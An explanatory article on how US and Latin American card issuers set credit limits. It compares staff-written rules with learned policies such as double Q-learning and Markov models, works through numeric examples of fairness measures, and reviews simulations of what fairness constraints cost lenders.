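# Algorithmic credit card limits and unequal access to credit

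## How credit card limits are set, and what a fair limit could mean

A credit card limit is the most a cardholder may owe on a card at one time. The issuer, usually a bank, sets the limit when it opens the account and can change it later. At the end of 2023, about 208 million people in the United States, 78% of adults, had a card in their own name, according to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report to Congress from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In 2024, the limits on US consumer cards totaled $5.7 trillion.

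For most of the credit card's history, staff set credit limits themselves or wrote the rules that determined them. Issuers increasingly use models that learn from customer records to set them instead. This change could narrow or widen the differences in credit between women and men, between racial groups, and between people with long and short credit records. Much depends on what the models replace and on what one means by a fair limit.

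### The decisions behind a card

An issuer first approves or refuses the application. In 2024 eight large US issuers approved 41% of applications for general purpose cards, the kind that most shops accept. The approval rate rose steeply with the applicant's credit score, a number (usually between 300 and 850) that ranks people by how likely they are to repay, based on their past borrowing. The issuers approved 84% of applicants with scores of 800 or more, 31% of those between 620 and 659, and 13% of those below 620.

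An approved applicant then gets an interest rate and a first limit. In 2024, new general purpose accounts at large banks carried an average rate of 27.5% a year. Rates varied fairly little by credit score, from 30.0% for people with scores under 620 to 25.8% for people at 760 or above. Limits varied far more. A new cardholder with a score of 800 or more received about $12,000, while one with a score between 620 and 659 received about $2,500. Issuers therefore sort people mainly by whether they get a card and how much they may owe on it, and less by price, so two groups can pay similar rates and still have very unequal access to credit.

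A card limit also works differently from a fixed loan. Someone who takes out a $5,000 personal loan receives the full amount and repays it on a schedule, while someone with a $5,000 card limit may owe nothing this month and $4,900 the next. The customer decides how much of the limit to use, so the issuer has to guess. Roughly half of active US accounts belong to revolvers, who carry a balance from month to month and pay interest on it. The rest belong to transactors, who pay in full each month and owe no interest, so the issuer earns its money on them from merchant fees. Utilization, the balance as a share of the limit, averaged 23% in 2023 but was above 90% for people with credit scores under 580. An extra $1,000 of limit makes little difference this month to a typical cardholder, but it lets someone who has reached their limit borrow $1,000 more.

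US rules let a card issuer raise or cut a customer's limit without the customer's consent, but allow it to raise the interest rate on money already owed only in narrow circumstances. An issuer that finds a customer riskier or safer than it thought can therefore change the limit more easily than the rate. Many issuers use a strategy called low-and-grow, in which they open accounts with small limits and raise them for customers who prove reliable or profitable. In July 2024, about 1.3% of general purpose cards had their limit raised. Issuers start most increases themselves, and customers who ask for one get it only about a third of the time, according to figures the CFPB collected for an earlier report. Cuts are rarer and can come "without warning or subsequent explanation", according to the CFPB's *Credit Card Line Decreases*.

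Federal law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, but not why they grant a particular amount or set particular terms, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). An applicant approved for an initial limit of $500 may therefore learn less about the lender's reasons than one who was refused.

### From credit managers to learned policies

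Before the 1970s, credit managers relied on what they called "judgment" or "intuition". According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, this often included the belief that women could not manage money and the expectation that they would stop earning once they had children. A woman typically needed a man to co-sign, whatever her income. Lenders introduced statistical scoring in the mid-twentieth century partly to remove such prejudices from credit decisions, although some scoring systems continued to use sex and marital status until Congress prohibited it.

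To build a credit scorecard, developers take a large set of past accounts, mark as "bad" those that fell seriously behind (usually by more than 60 or 90 days), and look for the facts that best separated bad accounts from good ones. The national credit bureaus' scores use five kinds of information: past payment problems, current debts and how heavily the person uses their credit, the length of the credit history, recent applications, and the types of credit held. The issuer then chooses a cutoff score to match the loss rate it will accept. This account comes from *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, writes for its examiners.

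The handbook also contains a small worked example. A bank has two scores, its own and a bureau's, for 2,500 borrowers spread evenly over a grid of 25 cells. Using a cutoff on its own score alone, it accepts 1,500 people, of whom 5.7% fall behind at some point. If it uses both scores and accepts the 15 safest cells, it still accepts 1,500 people, and the share who fall behind drops to 5.1%. Going by the grid, 300 people who were accepted under the first rule are now rejected, and 300 others are accepted instead. Whether this better prediction helps or hurts a group depends on who is in those two sets of 300.

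Large issuers leave few decisions to people. According to the OCC, software usually approves applicants with high scores and rejects those with low ones, and only borderline cases go to an underwriter. At small banks with few applications, a person more often makes the decision, using the score as one input. Staff can overrule a score in either direction, and examiners monitor these overrides because a large number of them may indicate illegal discrimination.

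Issuers mostly set limits using expert rules, which are rules written by staff. For a first limit, they group customers by credit score and internal findings and assign an amount to each group, with less for lower scores. Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2023) describe this practice in *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* and add that the industry has no standard method for later adjustments. A typical expert rule for an adjustment would be "raise the limit after six months without a late payment".

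At some banks, a committee sets credit limits by hand. At Venezolano de Crédito in Caracas, a risk committee met every two weeks, fixed one percentage increase for the session, and decided which of a random selection of cardholders would get it. Pestana and Areyan (2025), in *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning*, trained a model on 10,000 of those decisions, leaving out age and gender, and compared it with the committee on 153 new cases. The committee granted 116 increases and the model 120, with strong agreement on individual cases. In one disagreement, a committee member said the main reason for refusing was the client's youth. The model, which had no data on age, found the same client eligible. Automation removed a prejudice in this case, but the model was trained on the committee's past decisions, not on who repaid, so it could still have learned any committee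 habit that shows up in other data, such as the age of the account.

Here, a learned policy is a rule for granting or changing limits that an algorithm derives from data by maximizing a stated objective. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues built one for a Latin American "super-app", a phone application that sells everything from grocery delivery to loans. The company was pursuing low-and-grow and had been raising limits ad hoc. Their algorithm either raises a customer's limit or leaves it alone, and its objective is revenue minus provisions, the money a lender sets aside for expected losses. *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025), by two employees of the Luxembourg card issuer Advanzia Bank, tests a similar idea on simulated German cardholders. Its algorithm can keep a limit or raise it by up to 40% at a time, and aims to maximize profit over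 24 months.

Attempts to calculate optimal credit limits predate the methods now in use. Budd and Taylor (2015), in *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers*, trace mathematical models of the problem back to 1970. In practice, the line between expert rules and learned policies is blurry. A bank can feed a neural network's risk estimate into a table of score bands that staff wrote, so that machine learning improves the score but the expert rule still sets the limit. Some banks also use scores that predict how a customer's profitability would respond to different limits, which is close to a learned policy.

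For credit cards, the realistic alternative to a learned policy is usually an expert rule applied to a credit score, rather than a loan officer's gut feeling. Both are automatic and rely on credit records. An expert rule treats everyone in a score band the same, including people whose thin files (records too short or sparse to predict much) put them in a lower band than their finances deserve. A learned policy may be able to identify those people. Unlike the expert rule, it is also designed to increase profit directly, which can conflict with safety. The OCC warns, for example, that scores for expected revenue tend to be higher for riskier borrowers.

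### Fairness in a yes-or-no decision

Lawyers distinguish two ways a lender can discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face produces unequal results for a protected group. In a disparate impact case, the lender can defend the unequal results by arguing that the rule serves a legitimate business need, and the other side can reply that a less discriminatory alternative was available, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*.

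Computer scientists have defined several measures of unequal results. One requires equal approval rates across groups. Another requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, which allows a lender to refuse more people in a group with more defaults. A third, calibration, requires that predicted risk match the actual default rate within each group, so that a given score means the same risk in every group. A lender can meet one of these measures and fall far short on another.

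| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and repay | 76 | 38 |
| Default rate among the approved | 5% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 95% | 63% |

Approved applicants default at the same rate in both groups, but members of group B get a card half as often as members of group A, and more than a third of those in group B who would have repaid get no card. Comparing only the default rates would not reveal this unequal access.

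These figures can arise without prejudice. Suppose the lender uses a score with three bands, and the score is accurate for both groups.

| Score band | Share who repay | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 80 | 40 |
| Middle | 40% | 10 | 55 |
| Low | 0% | 10 | 5 |

The lender approves the high band and refuses everyone else. It never looks at group membership, so there is no disparate treatment. Group B's difficulty is in the middle band, where the lender cannot distinguish the 22 people who would repay from the 33 who would not. A group with many thin credit files could easily show this pattern.

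Closing the gaps with the same score would lead to many more defaults. To approve 80 people in group B, the lender would have to accept 40 from the middle band, 24 of whom would default. The default rate among group B's cardholders would rise from 5% to about 33%. Approving good payers at equal rates across groups would require even more approvals, roughly 48 extra, with about 29 extra defaults. A lower cutoff for group B alone would also be disparate treatment, because it would treat applicants differently by group.

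Now suppose the lender obtains alternative data, meaning information from outside credit records, such as the money moving through a bank account. The lender uses it to identify 19 of the 22 good payers in group B's middle band, but also approves one defaulter. Group B now has 60 approvals, of whom 57 repay. The default rate among those approved is still 5%, and 95% of good payers get a card, as in group A. The approval rates still differ, at 80% for group A and 60% for group B, because the groups repay at different rates.

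So a shortage of information explains only part of the conflict between the measures. Kumar and colleagues point out that a lender generally cannot satisfy both calibration and the stricter requirement that good payers have the same chance of approval in every group, and that defaulters do too. Even the improved lender fails this requirement, since it approves 4 of the 20 defaulters in group A and 3 of the 40 in group B.

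All the measures that refer to repayment share a weakness. The example gives the number of refused people who would have repaid, but a real lender never sees that number. Past repayment may also reflect unfair terms or unequal pay, in which case measuring equality against that record carries the old unfairness forward.

### From approval to an amount

For limits, the nearest thing to equal approval rates is equal average limits, but the comparison depends on whether the average covers all applicants or only cardholders. Suppose the original lender, before it had the alternative data, gives every approved applicant $6,000. The groups' average limits are then equal among cardholders. If refused applicants are counted as zero, however, group A averages $4,800 and group B $2,400. The lender now tries low-and-grow and approves 40 people from group B's middle band with limits of $500. Approval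 rates become equal at 80%, and the gap per applicant shrinks from $2,400 to $2,200. But group B's average among cardholders falls to $3,250, which is $2,750 below group A's. A study of cardholders alone would therefore show group B doing worse than before.

Equal treatment of those who would repay is harder to apply to credit limits, because whether someone would repay depends on the amount. A customer may be able to repay $1,000 but not $10,000, so the fair comparison is between people who could repay the same amount. Researchers can't observe that amount directly, so they compare people with similar incomes, credit scores and debts. How well this works depends on how accurately those records describe people in each group.

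Calibration also becomes more demanding, because the issuer's forecast has to be right for each group at every limit it might grant, including limits it has never granted to people in that group. Past data can be badly misleading because issuers gave high limits to safe customers. High limits therefore go with few defaults in the records, and a naive model might predict that raising limits is harmless. Causal methods try to avoid this error. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Causal Learning* (2024) proposes estimating the effect of a given increase on each customer, compared with leaving the limit unchanged. These estimates will probably be worst for groups in which few people have ever held high limits.

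Credit limits can also be judged by whether the last dollar lent to each group is equally profitable, a measure with no obvious use for yes-or-no decisions. A lender seeking profit should keep raising a customer's limit until another dollar would no longer be profitable. If the last dollar of limit earns more on women than on men, the lender has stopped too early with women and is missing out on profit, which would be good evidence of bias or a poor model. Average profit would not work as a test, because a few very profitable customers can raise the average of a group whose last dollar earns nothing.

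Budd and Taylor work out the stopping point for a transactor. In their example the bank earns 0.54% of each purchase and pays 0.07% of the limit every month to fund it, whether the customer uses it or not:

expected monthly profit = 0.0054 × expected purchases − 0.0007 × limit

The best limit is the one at which another dollar of limit adds about 13 cents of expected purchases, since 0.0007 divided by 0.0054 is roughly 0.13. For a customer who makes one purchase a day averaging $20, that limit is $798. For one whose daily purchase averages $40, it is $1,596. Both have about an 11% chance of having a purchase declined during the month. Nobody defaults in this model, so the second limit is double the first only because the second customer spends twice as much. Limits can therefore differ widely between groups with unequal incomes even when the last dollar of limit earns the same profit on each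 customer.

This measure does not protect the borrower either. In the profit formula that Bousoulas and Grassitelli use, the lender earns interest from a revolver who repays and loses the unrecovered balance from one who defaults. At 27.5% interest, with nothing recovered after a default, a dollar of debt breaks even when the chance of default is about 22%, before funding and running costs. A lender could therefore treat two groups exactly equally on this measure while lending to people even though one in five of them will fail to repay.

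All of these comparisons except the one based on profit assume that more credit is better for the customer, and often it is. If a transactor who spends $1,500 a month has their limit raised from $2,000 to $5,000, they still pay no interest, they have a reserve for emergencies, and their utilization falls from 75% to 30%. Because credit bureaus count high utilization against a person, the higher limit can improve their score and with it their next limit. A low limit can have the opposite effect, so a small initial difference may contribute to later ones.

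A revolver who is already at the $2,000 ceiling may borrow the additional $3,000. At 27.5%, that costs $825 a year in interest, and if they cannot keep up with the payments, they end up with a larger debt and a damaged credit record. Most people borrow only part of an increase. In a randomized trial at a large Turkish bank, which Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues summarize, borrowing in the first quarter rose by an average of 0.11 lira for every extra lira of limit. People behave very differently around that average, however, and a table of average limits by group would count the transactor's increase and the revolver's as the same $3,000 gain.

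## Simulations of limit policies learned from data

A randomized trial like the one at the Turkish bank is the most direct way to find out how customers respond to higher limits. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues ruled one out for the RappiCard, the credit card of the Latin American super-app Rappi, because they thought seemingly random changes would give customers a poor experience and the effect of each change would take three months to show. Instead, they built a simulator from statistical models that predict how much a customer will owe over the next three months if the limit rises and if it stays the same. An algorithm then tried tens of millions of decisions in the simulator and recorded which were profitable.

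### Learning a policy for the RappiCard

The simulator is based on the records of 12,258 cardholders who were up to date with their payments at the end of August 2021. The records include 3,290 past limit increases, nearly all by the same percentage, so the algorithm cannot choose the size of an increase.

Predicting a balance takes two steps. One model predicts whether a customer will owe nothing (because they pay in full or don't use the card), up to about $76 on average, or more. A second model predicts the amount for customers expected to owe something. The predictions were rough. For customers held out for testing, the typical error was $132, about half the error from guessing the average balance for everyone. The errors added up to 54% of all the money owed.

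Rappi also has data that a bank doesn't, such as how many delivery addresses a customer has registered and which products they order. Adding this app data barely helped the first model, whose accuracy score rose from 0.65 to 0.66 out of 1. It slightly increased the errors for larger balances, so the final simulator leaves it out. This is a little disappointing for people with thin credit files, whom alternative data is supposed to help, although these customers already had a record on the card itself and the models were predicting balances rather than default. Earlier research on super-app data had found a moderate gain in predicting default, according to the study.

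The researchers trained the policy on data from 11,101 customers who were up to date and had held the card for at least three months. The algorithm describes each customer by six variables: average utilization, the share of the bill they pay, spending, missed payments, current limit and interest rate. A seventh variable is the growth in the company's provisions from decisions already made for other customers. The algorithm divides each variable into bands, such as utilization between 20% and 25%, so every customer falls into one row of a large table.

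Each row has two entries, which estimate the profit from raising the limit and from keeping it. Their initial values carry no information about profit. For each customer, the algorithm usually makes the choice with the higher entry, but one time in ten it chooses at random so that it keeps testing both. The simulator returns a profit or a loss, and the algorithm moves the entry for that choice 1% of the way toward the new result. After each pass through the portfolio, it shuffles the customers and starts again, about 3,000 times.

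This method is Q-learning, which is known to overestimate the value of its choices because, when the entries are noisy, the higher of two is often too high by chance. The version used here, double Q-learning, keeps two tables. It uses one to pick the better choice and the other to estimate that choice's value, so the same chance error is less likely to affect both the choice and the estimate.

The finished policy raised the limits of 19% of customers. In the simulator, it earned more than each of seven alternatives: raising limits at random, raising all of them, raising none, raising them for everyone without a missed payment, imitating Rappi's past decisions, raising them only for the 15% of customers with the best credit bureau scores, and raising them only for the top 5%.

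This result is weaker than it sounds, because the algorithm was trained and scored in the same simulator. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, which is to raise a limit whenever the predicted gain is positive. That is the best possible policy in this set-up, because the profit from one customer does not depend on what the lender decides for anyone else. Double Q-learning can only approximate it with a coarse table. The simpler rule also makes fairness easier to examine, since one short formula shows who will tend to get an increase.

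### What an increase is worth to the lender

The reward for an increase is the expected profit with it minus the expected profit without it. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

gain = 3 × monthly interest × (1 − PD) × extra balance − PD × loss given default × credit conversion factor × extra limit

The 3 stands for three months. PD is the probability of default, and loss given default is the share of the debt that the lender never recovers. The credit conversion factor is the share of the unused limit that people typically draw before they default. The first half of the formula is the extra interest, and the second is the extra provision.

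Suppose raising a customer's limit from 1,000 to 1,300 would increase the average amount owed by 60. The probability of default is 5%, the loss given default is 0.75 and the conversion factor is 0.5. At 4% interest a month, the lender expects 6.84 in extra interest and sets aside 5.63 for expected losses, so it gains 1.21 and raises the limit. At 2% a month, the extra interest is only 3.42 and the lender would lose 2.21, so a customer with the same risk gets no increase.

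A higher interest rate can make a limit increase profitable even when the customer is riskier. With the other numbers unchanged, an increase for the customer on 2% is profitable only if the PD is below about 3.1%, while the customer on 4% can have a PD of up to 6.0%. The real spread in rates was similar, as the simulator's variables include annual rates of 32%, 55% and 65%. At 32%, an increase for the customer in the example would lose the lender 1.07, and at 65% it would earn 3.64.

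The formula includes interest but not merchant fees, so raising the limit of a transactor who keeps paying in full brings no gain and a loss of 5.63. Yet the learned policy gave many of its increases to customers who had been paying more than 90% of their bill. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this is because such customers may spend more with a higher limit and start paying interest if they no longer clear the whole balance.

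The formula also somewhat overstates the gain from raising a limit. It leaves out funding costs, assumes that a higher limit does not affect the probability of default (PD), and accounts for what happens after the third month only through the PD. It also calculates the provision from the balance before the increase. If the provision also covered the 60 of new debt, it would be 6.75, and the gain at 4% interest would fall from 1.21 to 0.09.

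### Would such a policy be fairer?

Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues write that objective methods could "enhance fairness in access to and conditions of financial products". Their study compares profits but reports no outcomes by sex, race, age or length of credit record, so it does not test this claim.

The seven numbers in the policy's table do not include a credit bureau score, and the PD comes from a regulatory model that uses things like payments, usage and missed bills on the card. Someone with a thin file who handles the card well for three months could therefore get an increase. A rule that reserves increases for the top 15% of bureau scores would probably exclude that person, and it also earned less than the policy in the simulation. However, the study doesn't report how many of the chosen 19% had low bureau scores.

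The signs about credit terms are less encouraging. The algorithm takes each customer's interest rate as given and mostly offers increases to people on higher rates. It can give someone more credit at 65% a year, but it can't lower the rate to 32%. The chosen customers were also probably riskier than average. They made up 19% of the portfolio, but the policy let provisions grow by as much as 46% of what raising everybody's limit would have required. Larger limit increases could also explain this difference, but that is less likely because the policy favored customers with low limits, for whom the same percentage increase means less money.

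The policy's effect on a protected group depends on the interest rates its members already pay. If women paid higher rates than men of equal risk, the policy would raise more women's limits. The gap in average limits would then narrow while women's interest bills grew. If women paid lower rates, they would get fewer increases, even though the policy doesn't use sex as an input. The model that Pestana and Areyan trained on a committee's decisions is not built to favor high rates, because it copies past choices instead of maximizing profit. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2025) use US regulatory data to examine whether real issuers target their increases at revolvers.

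### Customers who never got an increase

The simulator's data on what happens after a limit increase come from 3,290 cases that Rappi selected. If Rappi rarely raised the limits of people with low incomes, the simulator's predictions for them would be based on richer people who got increases and poorer people who didn't. Those predictions could be wrong in either direction. Customers who are short of money might borrow most of a new limit, producing more interest and more defaults than predicted, or they might keep the extra credit for emergencies and cost the lender almost nothing.

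If the simulator wrongly predicts a loss, the policy refuses the increase, and the refusal produces no data that could correct the mistake. Retraining on more records of the same kind doesn't help. The data also covers only people who already had a card, so it contains nothing about refused applicants, which is the usual problem with learning only from approved borrowers.

Causal methods can at least show where the data contain no comparable customers. In *Are causal effect estimations enough for optimal recommendations under multitreatment scenarios?*, Alfonso-Sánchez, Sendova and Bravo (2024) studied 257,640 cardholders of a fintech that had granted credit limit increases, which they sorted into six groups by size. For each group, they first estimated how likely each customer was to receive an increase of that size. An estimate of 0 or 1 meant that similar customers had either never or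 always received it, so they recorded its effect as "not defined". For everyone else, they estimated how much the increase would add to expected profit three months later.

They then tested three policies on 131,559 customers, 32% of whom had received an increase. The first chose whichever option had the highest estimated effect. It would have raised 93% of limits, which the researchers thought was too aggressive and likely to leave some customers with too much debt. The second judged each increase by the average of its worst 5% of estimates and would have raised 78%. The third also required predicted profit to exceed the customer's earlier profit, and would have raised 54%. Even with the same data and basic method, the share of customers given an increase depended heavily on how cautious the lender wanted to be.

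There is little evidence that the third policy is the best of these. Where it agreed with the company on the size of an increase, customers went on to earn the company 2.96% of their original limit. Where it would have refused an increase that the company granted, they earned the company 0.73%. But these are different customers, and the first group may have been more profitable even without the increase. The policy also selected 42,898 people whose limits the company had left unchanged. They were profitable at their old limits, earning the company 1.86%, but this isn't evidence of what they would have done with new ones.

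The algorithm chooses between doing nothing and the increases whose effects it can estimate, so a customer for whom every effect is undefined gets no increase. This caution is sensible for the lender, but customers to whom the company never gave increases will continue to get none. The check is also lenient, because any estimated probability above 0 and below 1 passes. A type of customer that received an increase one time in a thousand would pass, though the estimate would then be based on very few cases. The study's 17 kinds of variable don't include sex or race, so readers can't tell from it which groups these gaps affect.

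A live system could fill such gaps by granting some increases as experiments. *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025) describes a causal model that sets personal loan limits in a working online lending system. In its data, risk rises roughly linearly with the size of the increase, and much faster for customers with medium credit standing than for those with high standing. A lender using the model would want to give the medium group smaller increases unless that group brings in enough extra revenue. Risk could well rise at different rates for credit cards, because a cardholder can leave the new limit unused.

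### Markov models and the riskier borrower

Lenders were computing limit policies long before anyone applied Q-learning to the problem. They used Markov decision processes, which divide customers into states and use past records to estimate how likely customers are to move from each state to every other in the next month. Given these probabilities and the profit in each state, a computer can work out which limit earns the most in the long run. The method needs no trial and error, but it requires estimates of all the probabilities first. *Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* describes an early system of this kind, PORTICO, which chose both the interest rate and the limit for each cardholder at a large US bank.

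*Optimizing credit limit policies to maximize customer lifetime value* (So and Thomas, 2007) gives the fullest picture of what such a model recommends. It used a UK bank's monthly records from 2001 to 2004, with more than 50,000 cases. A customer's state combined the current limit, grouped into eight bands, with a behavioral score, which rates how well someone has been managing the account. The model could raise limits but not lower them.

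At the same limit, customers with lower scores earned the bank more, because the model treats profit as 2% of the balance and these customers owe more. In the top band, with limits above £5,500, the lowest-scoring regular customers brought in £60.30 a month and the highest-scoring £14.60. Accounts already classed as at risk brought in £114.40. An account that went bad, through bankruptcy or a write-off, cost the bank £5,727.

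The resulting policy moved almost every regular customer directly to the top limit band. The exceptions are strange, because among people with limits of £500 or less, the policy raised the limits of the two lower score groups to more than £5,500 but left those of the two best groups unchanged.

The transition tables suggest why the model gave risky customers such high limits. Among accounts in the lowest score group, 0.24% went bad in a month if the limit was £500 or less, but only 0.13% if it was above £5,500. The bank had probably given its high limits to safer customers, but the model treats the difference as an effect of the limit. In the model, raising a low-scoring customer's limit from £500 to more than £5,500 therefore cuts their risk almost in half.

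Some states in So and Thomas's model contained no defaults, and a model that treats their default rate as zero will lend to customers in those states too freely. So and Thomas replaced the zero with a cautious upper estimate based on the number of accounts. At a 95% confidence level, the estimate would be 0.6% for 500 accounts without a default and 5.8% for 50. The method is sound, but a lender that applied it separately to a small group, such as people with a rare kind of thin file, would treat them as riskier merely because there were few of them.

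The published version of the model, in So and Thomas's *Modelling the profitability of credit cards by Markov decision processes* (2011), keeps the behavioral score as the state and the limit as the monthly decision. So and Thomas also tested whether next month's score depends on the last two months or only on the latest one.

### Advanzia's ten steps

The algorithm in the Advanzia Bank study has ten options each month, while Rappi's had two. Bousoulas and Grassitelli simulated 1,000 customers who resemble German borrowers with poor or middling credit. These customers started with limits between €100 and €500 and could reach at most €10,000. The study compares two learning algorithms with a conventional optimizer that has access to the whole simulation in advance.

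| | Optimizer | Actor-critic | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit at the end | about €10,000 | about €8,800 | about €8,400 |
| Monthly profit once limits settled | €31,000 | €27,000 | €24,000 |
| Total profit over 24 months | €458,000 | €312,000 | €349,000 |

Double DQN is Double Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Actor-critic uses one network to choose the increase and another to judge how good the customer's situation is. It lost more money in its early months and earned more later. (The study isn't consistent about its totals, and its conclusion credits the best algorithm with more than €380,000.)

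The optimizer's average limit reached the €10,000 maximum, so that cap constrained it rather than the customers' risk. Both learning algorithms raised the limits of customers who started at about €300 to more than €8,000 within two years, in a population where the simulated chance of default was around 16%.

Much of this follows from the simulator's assumption that utilization rises with the square root of the limit. With the example values given, a customer owes about €21 with a €300 limit and about €4,000 with a €10,000 limit, so a 33-fold increase in the limit raises debt 190-fold. An extra euro of limit adds about 10 cents of debt at the bottom of the range, close to the 11 cents in the Turkish trial, but 60 cents at the top. If real customers borrowed less of each increase, the revenue that justifies the high limits would be smaller.

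A comparison of groups in this simulation would show hardly any inequality under the optimizer, because nearly everyone gets the maximum limit. Few people would call that fair to the borrowers who default at that limit. Bousoulas and Grassitelli put no fairness constraint on their algorithms and mention one only as a possible improvement.

### What a fairness constraint costs

Researchers have tested such constraints in simulations of repeated lending, most of which model only the decision to approve or deny a loan. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, and the lender faces the same population again in the next round.

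*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) made this kind of model well known. Its simulation uses the distributions of US credit scores for two racial groups. Repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only of people with more than a two-in-three chance of repaying. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank expects to profit only from people with more than a four-in-five chance. People between those two thresholds would benefit from loans that the bank would rather not make. When the bank had to approve both groups at equal rates, it lent to enough Black applicants below the lower threshold that the group's average score fell. The average did not fall when the bank had to equalize approval rates only among people who would repay. It also did not fall under equal overall approval rates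 when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the clearest figures for how much profit a lender loses by meeting a fairness target. The target is for people who would repay to have nearly the same chance of approval in both groups. The simulated lender starts with funds of 1,000, earns 0.2 on a repaid loan, loses 0.8 on a default, and learns nothing about the people it refuses.

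| Lender's method | Gap in approval rates among those who would repay | Gain on funds of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Check fairness among accepted borrowers (three methods) | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
| Estimate outcomes for refused applicants | 0.03 | 246 |
| The same, but always refuse the least promising | 0.05 | 326 |
| Know every applicant's true outcome | 0.05 | 157 |

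The three methods in the second row have almost no effect because they check for equality only among accepted applicants, where the approval rate is always 100% in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, and they penalize the lender when the accepted and refused applicants become too different to compare. The penalty makes the lender accept some doubtful applicants to learn about them. This approach nearly closes the gap between the groups but reduces profit by 61%.

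That is a large loss, but it comes from a simplified simulation with ten possible scores and very costly defaults. The version that always refused the least promising applicants gave up 48% and still met the target. Oddly, the lender that knew everyone's true outcome earned the least, so the loans made in order to learn can't explain all of the loss.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They define the price of fairness as the share of the maximum profit that a lender gives up, and their fairness target is a small difference between the groups' average scores. They prove that in a single round the price can approach 100%, even for two groups with nearly identical scores. Over many rounds it can fall to almost zero if the lender makes loans to everyone whose score should rise, including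 people on whom it expects to lose money at first. As their scores rise, these borrowers become profitable and make up for the early losses. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy both narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than a policy that maximized each round's profit.

The proofs need generous assumptions. One version assumes that nearly everyone who gets a loan repays it, and the other lets the lender observe several loans per person before it updates their score. The lender also knows each person's chance of repaying, whereas the lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' work has to find this out at its own expense. Jabbari and Wang used real credit scores only for the single round, and the long simulation uses invented ones. The patient lender also needs to keep the customer until the investment pays off, and a cardholder with a better score can easily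 move to another bank.

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) reports a smaller simulation, also on synthetic data, in which requiring equal approval rates across groups among good payers usually reduced profit less than requiring them among all applicants. Removing the protected trait from the model was both more profitable and fairer than either requirement. That result depends heavily on how closely the synthetic data tie the trait to borrowers' other characteristics.

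None of these four simulations sets an amount, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave choices among several actions to future research. Rappi's formula can illustrate how a fairness rule could go wrong when applied to limits. Take 100 women and 100 men, all with the risk and borrowing of the customer in the worked example. Suppose that 50 of the women and 20 of the men pay 4% a month, and the rest pay 2%. The most profitable policy raises the limits of those 50 women and 20 men and gains about 85. If a rule now requires equal numbers of increases, the lender can raise 30 more men's limits, which costs it about 66, or cancel 30 of the women's increases, which costs about 36. It will choose the cancellations, which close the gap without giving any man more credit. A rule that instead required increases for at least half of each group would prevent this, but would cost the lender about 66.

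## Who gains and who loses when the risk model improves

Rappi's algorithm took each customer's probability of default (PD) as given. A lender can also keep its rules and replace the model that estimates the PD. To study this change, researchers use old records to predict default with a traditional model and a newer one. They see whose predicted risk rises or falls, and check both sets of predictions against which borrowers defaulted. Most of this work covers mortgages or household debt in general, but card issuers use the same kind of estimate to approve applicants and set limits.

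### Why better predictions divide people

Suppose a traditional model gives 300 applicants the same PD of 10%, and 30 of them default. A newer model splits the same people into 200 with a PD of 5% and 100 with a PD of 20%, and both predictions are accurate. The average is still 10%, but the predictions are more spread out. Neither model has any data on group membership.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
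| Applicants | 240 | 60 |
| PD falls from 10% to 5% | 170 | 30 |
| PD rises from 10% to 20% | 70 | 30 |
| Average PD in the new model | 9.4% | 12.5% |

Some people in each group gain and others lose, but 71% of group A gain, compared with only 50% of group B. The effect on access depends on the lender's cutoff. A lender that accepts a PD of up to 12% used to approve everyone and now refuses 29% of group A and 50% of group B. One that accepts only up to 8% used to refuse everyone and now approves 71% of group A and 50% of group B. The approval gap grows from zero to 21 points in both cases, although in the second case nobody is worse off. Card issuers approve most applicants with high credit scores and few with low ones, so with a more accurate model they would probably refuse a few high scorers they now approve and approve some low scorers they now refuse.

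*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found unequal gains of this kind in US mortgages. It compared logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest was more accurate for every racial group, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to see their predicted risk fall. In a simple model of the lending market, the random forest's predictions also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups.

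There are two possible reasons for this, and they have different remedies. One is that a random forest is more flexible than a simple regression on income, which assumes that risk changes with income in one regular way. If risk climbs steeply at very low incomes, the random forest will fit that curve and raise the predicted probability of default (PD) for poor borrowers of every race. Black borrowers then lose more on average only because a larger share of them are poor.

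The other possible reason is triangulation, in which a model infers a trait it was not given from a combination of others. Neighborhood, income and loan size, for example, may together predict race fairly well. Suppose Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same recorded finances, perhaps because they have less family wealth to fall back on. A model that can infer race will then assign a higher probability of default to anyone who resembles a Black borrower in the data, including people with wealthy families.

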